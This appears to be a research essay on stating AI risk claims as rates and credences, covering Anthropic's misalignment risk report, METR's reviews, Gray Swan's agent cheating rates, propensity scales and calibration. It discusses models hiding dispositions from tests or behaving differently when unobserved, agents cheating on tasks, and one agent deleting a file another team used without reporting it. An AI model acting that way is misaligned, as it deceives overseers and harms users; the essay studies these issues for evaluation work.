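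Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% credence in the disposition, and thinks the tests would catch it nine times in ten unless the model can hide it. If the assessor is certain that the model cannot hide it, clean tests lower the credence to 1.1%. If the assessor has a 10% credence that the model can hide it from every test, they lower it only to 2.1%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that the model is hiding the disposition, which further tests of the same kind could not rule out. (This assumes that the ability to hide is equally likely with and without the disposition.)

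Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion about pervasive misalignment but doubts some of the evidence. He thinks awareness of being tested could undermine the alignment assessment more than Anthropic allows. He also worries that the company could train its models toward whatever the assessment measures, and notes that Claude raised the same concern in a review that Anthropic included in the report.

The claim about context-dependent misalignment mixes a credence with a rate, because it also depends on how often the triggering context arises. The arguments for it resemble those for the pervasive kind but are weaker, since rarer behaviour is easier to miss. A further argument is that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough to do so. This argument concerns ability rather than propensity, so it could fail for a more capable model with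 the same dispositions.

Calling a disposition "context-dependent" also makes it sound rarer than it may be. Mowshowitz points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a disposition would rarely appear in tests but could be very common in use.

He also rejects the claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, the company's detection methods have already failed, so there is less reason to trust its safeguards. The objection is sound, because the last factor in the formula has to be the share of harm that safeguards would miss in exactly those cases. Anthropic seems to have partly allowed for this, since it uses the stronger word "likely" for the other kinds.

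On Mowshowitz's reading, these claims together imply a "very low" risk, the same rating as in February, but Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become less certain. A reader could not tell from the two ratings alone whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure. Stating the rate and the credence separately would have shown which had changed.

Anthropic does better at stating what could invalidate its claims. It says its assessment could be wrong because of stronger covert capabilities, context-dependent misalignment, models recognising tests more often than the company believes, or sudden changes in capabilities or propensities as models grow.

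### METR's reviews

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The disagreement is therefore about how well the argument supports the rating.

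METR's agreement should count as some evidence, but less than a second measurement would. The reviewers used Anthropic's own account of the evidence, so they would probably have missed any kind of misbehaviour that the company had failed to notice.

In November METR reviewed another section of the same report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research, this time with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "Low" is so broad that two assessors can agree on it and still disagree about whether a model has crossed an important threshold. Disagreements are easier to locate when a claim has separate parts, because a reviewer can, for example, accept the measured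 rate and reject the credence about untested conditions.

### A cheating rate of 0.8%

Unlike Anthropic's claims, the security company Gray Swan's results are numerical. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In the December 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of 20 models, while Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

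The table turns the 0.8% into a complete claim as far as possible and marks what the figure leaves open.

| Part of the claim | GPT-6.2 Astra's result | Left open by the 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Model and set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra, working as an agent | Prompt, tools and settings |
| Behaviour and judge | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | Who judged each run, and how often they were wrong |
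| Operating conditions | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with equal weight | How often such situations arise in real work |
| Unit and time span | One run of one task | How many tasks a user runs, and over what period |
| Rate and interval | 0.8% | Number of runs and the interval |
| Credence | None | How likely a much higher rate is in other conditions |
| Dependence | None | Whether the cheating was concentrated in a few scenarios |
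| What would void it | None | Which updates to the model or its tools would require a new test |

Faisal adds that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be one case of cheating, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.4%. But GPT-6.2 Sol's result was 1.1%, which is impossible with 125 runs, so there must have been more. With 500 runs and four cases of cheating, the interval would be about 0.2% to 2.0%.

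Customers are likely to ask how the model behaves on other tasks, and more runs of the same scenarios would not help much to answer that. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios, in 20% of runs, so its average over all 25 is 0.8%. If the scenarios were a random sample of ordinary tasks, the share of tasks on which the model sometimes cheats could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. But they are not a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them to find out whether agents cheat.

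Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret. A single scenario could account for the whole gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, if Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 83% of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. The result for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is much more robust, because the model must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8%.

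Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This protects the comparison between models but makes it harder for customers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

The 0.8% supports only the narrow claim that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated, by Gray Swan's criteria, on 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote and weighted equally. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that the larger problems will appear where the stakes are higher. That may be right, but it is a credence about conditions the test did not include. A model might be more careful when the stakes are high, or it might have more to gain from cheating.

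### A position instead of a rate

If Gray Swan replaced a few scenarios with more tempting ones, its average would change even with the same models. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to avoid this problem with the positions and bands described earlier. They call their formula bilogistic because it multiplies two S-shaped logistic curves, one for each edge of an item's band.

With a narrow band, the plain product of two curves stays well below 1 even in the middle. The researchers therefore make the edges steeper for narrow bands and rescale the result. If w is half the width of the band, they replace the steepness a in the earlier formula with a′ and scale the peak with A, where

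a′ = a + e^(1/w) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′w)².

The probability of a good answer is then 1 in the middle of every band and about one half at its edges. If the upper edge goes to infinity, the formula becomes a standard one for measuring ability, in which a higher θ always makes a good answer more likely. To place a model on the scale, the researchers give it many items and choose the θ that makes its pattern of good and bad answers most probable.

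Changing the mix of items changes a model's failure rate but not its position on the scale. For example, a fairly cautious model might be at θ = 2 on the scale of risk aversion, with a = 1. It answers well 17% of the time on items with a band from −3 to 1, which punish caution, and 90% of the time on items with a band from −1 to 3. It therefore fails 68% of a test with four items of the first type for every one of the second, and 25% of a test with the proportions reversed, although its position is 2 in both.

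The position and the bands together replace the per-context probability p(x). To predict failures in real use, an assessor still needs the operating conditions D(x), which describe how often each kind of item occurs. As long as the bands are right, the assessor can predict the result for a new mix of items without running the model again.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of models on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about. They predicted behaviour better from a model's propensities and capabilities together than from either alone. They report that ultracrepidarianism helped on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the text provided.

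The bands are less certain than they appear in the formula. For their set of 28 propensities, Romero and colleagues had one language model write 8,376 items with intended bands and another judge the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two sets of bands matched exactly on 30.5% of items, and to within one level at both ends on 83.2%. A one-level difference can matter a great deal. If the first band in the example ended at 2 instead of 1, the cautious model would answer well about 52% of the time, not 17%.

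A position is also a poor summary of rare, sudden failures. The formula assumes that behaviour changes smoothly along the scale, so a model that acts normally in 9,999 contexts and destroys the backups in one would get a normal position. An assessor still needs a direct estimate of the sabotage rate in the contexts that matter and a credence about untested contexts.

### Words or numbers for credences

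Anthropic expressed its credences in words, which is defensible because an assessor who writes "3.7%" appears to know more about an untested disposition than anyone does. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case and found it difficult, especially where assessors had to judge uncertain future events.

Words like "unlikely" are difficult to combine or use in a decision. Anthropic describes its four supporting claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and its conclusion as "very unlikely". That may be a fair summary, but readers can't check it, because there is no rule for combining these words. Readers can also understand the same word very differently. Suppose a model is "unlikely" to have a harmful disposition that would make it fail on 1% of demands, and a regulator allows a failure probability of 0.001 per demand. The model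 complies if "unlikely" means 2%, which gives a failure probability of 0.0002, but not if it means 20%, which gives 0.002.

A range avoids most of the false precision of a single number. An assessor can state a credence of 1% to 5% and show whether the decision would be the same at both ends. A developer that prefers words can publish definitions for them, for example that "very unlikely" always means less than 5%. Either way, an outsider can see how the assessor reached the conclusion and what would change it.

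Barrett and colleagues also tried to make such numbers less dependent on one person's judgement. They adapted the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and revise, and used language models in place of the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, which is an advantage over a private judgement. But the procedure can produce the same error each time, and language models tend to share mistakes. The researchers recommend showing confidence visually instead of in text to executives who have to act on the result.

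### Whether anyone can check a credence about one model

If an assessor gives a 5% credence that a model has a harmful disposition, finding out whether the model has it cannot prove the 5% wrong. The number is still meaningful because we can check the assessor's record over many such claims, as we do with weather forecasts. An assessor is well calibrated if about 5% of the claims they give a 5% credence turn out to be true, and likewise for other credences.

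Calibration is not enough, because an assessor can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual models. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a disposition. One assessor gives every model 10%. Another gives 50% to 18 models, nine of which have it, and about 1% to the other 82, one of which has it. Both are well calibrated, but only the second assessor's credences help anyone choose a model. The Brier score distinguishes the two assessors. It is the average squared difference between the credence and the result (1 if the model has the disposition, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first assessor scores 0.09 and the second about 0.055.

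The sceptic's objection is stronger for AI models. If a disposition appears only when the model is unobserved, a wrong claim about it could count as correct for years. Claims about different models also tend to be right or wrong together. An assessor who uses the same method on 20 models from one developer could be wrong about all of them for the same reason.

Assessors can avoid some of this difficulty by making claims that are easier to settle. Of the 20 forecasts OpenAI's researchers made for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of 2, so if they had stated 75% confidence that each would be, their calibration would have been perfect. A record like this supports their judgement about common misbehaviour much more than their judgement about dispositions nobody has seen.

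Other researchers can test an assessor's credences about hidden dispositions by planting the dispositions themselves. They could secretly train some of 40 models to misbehave in particular contexts, then ask the assessor for a credence about each model. This is feasible, since Anthropic has already trained models to misbehave and Donnelly and colleagues built a model with a hidden response to tests. But planted dispositions may be easier to find than natural ones. Anthropic describes the misbehaviour in its experiments as obvious, so doing well on such models would be little evidence that an assessor can judge subtler cases.

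Very small credences remain almost impossible to check in this way. If an assessor gives 20 unrelated models a 5% credence each and none has the disposition, the true share could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a credence of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such claims, far more than the number of leading AI models, so an assessor who reports a credence that small is relying on the argument for it rather than on a track record.
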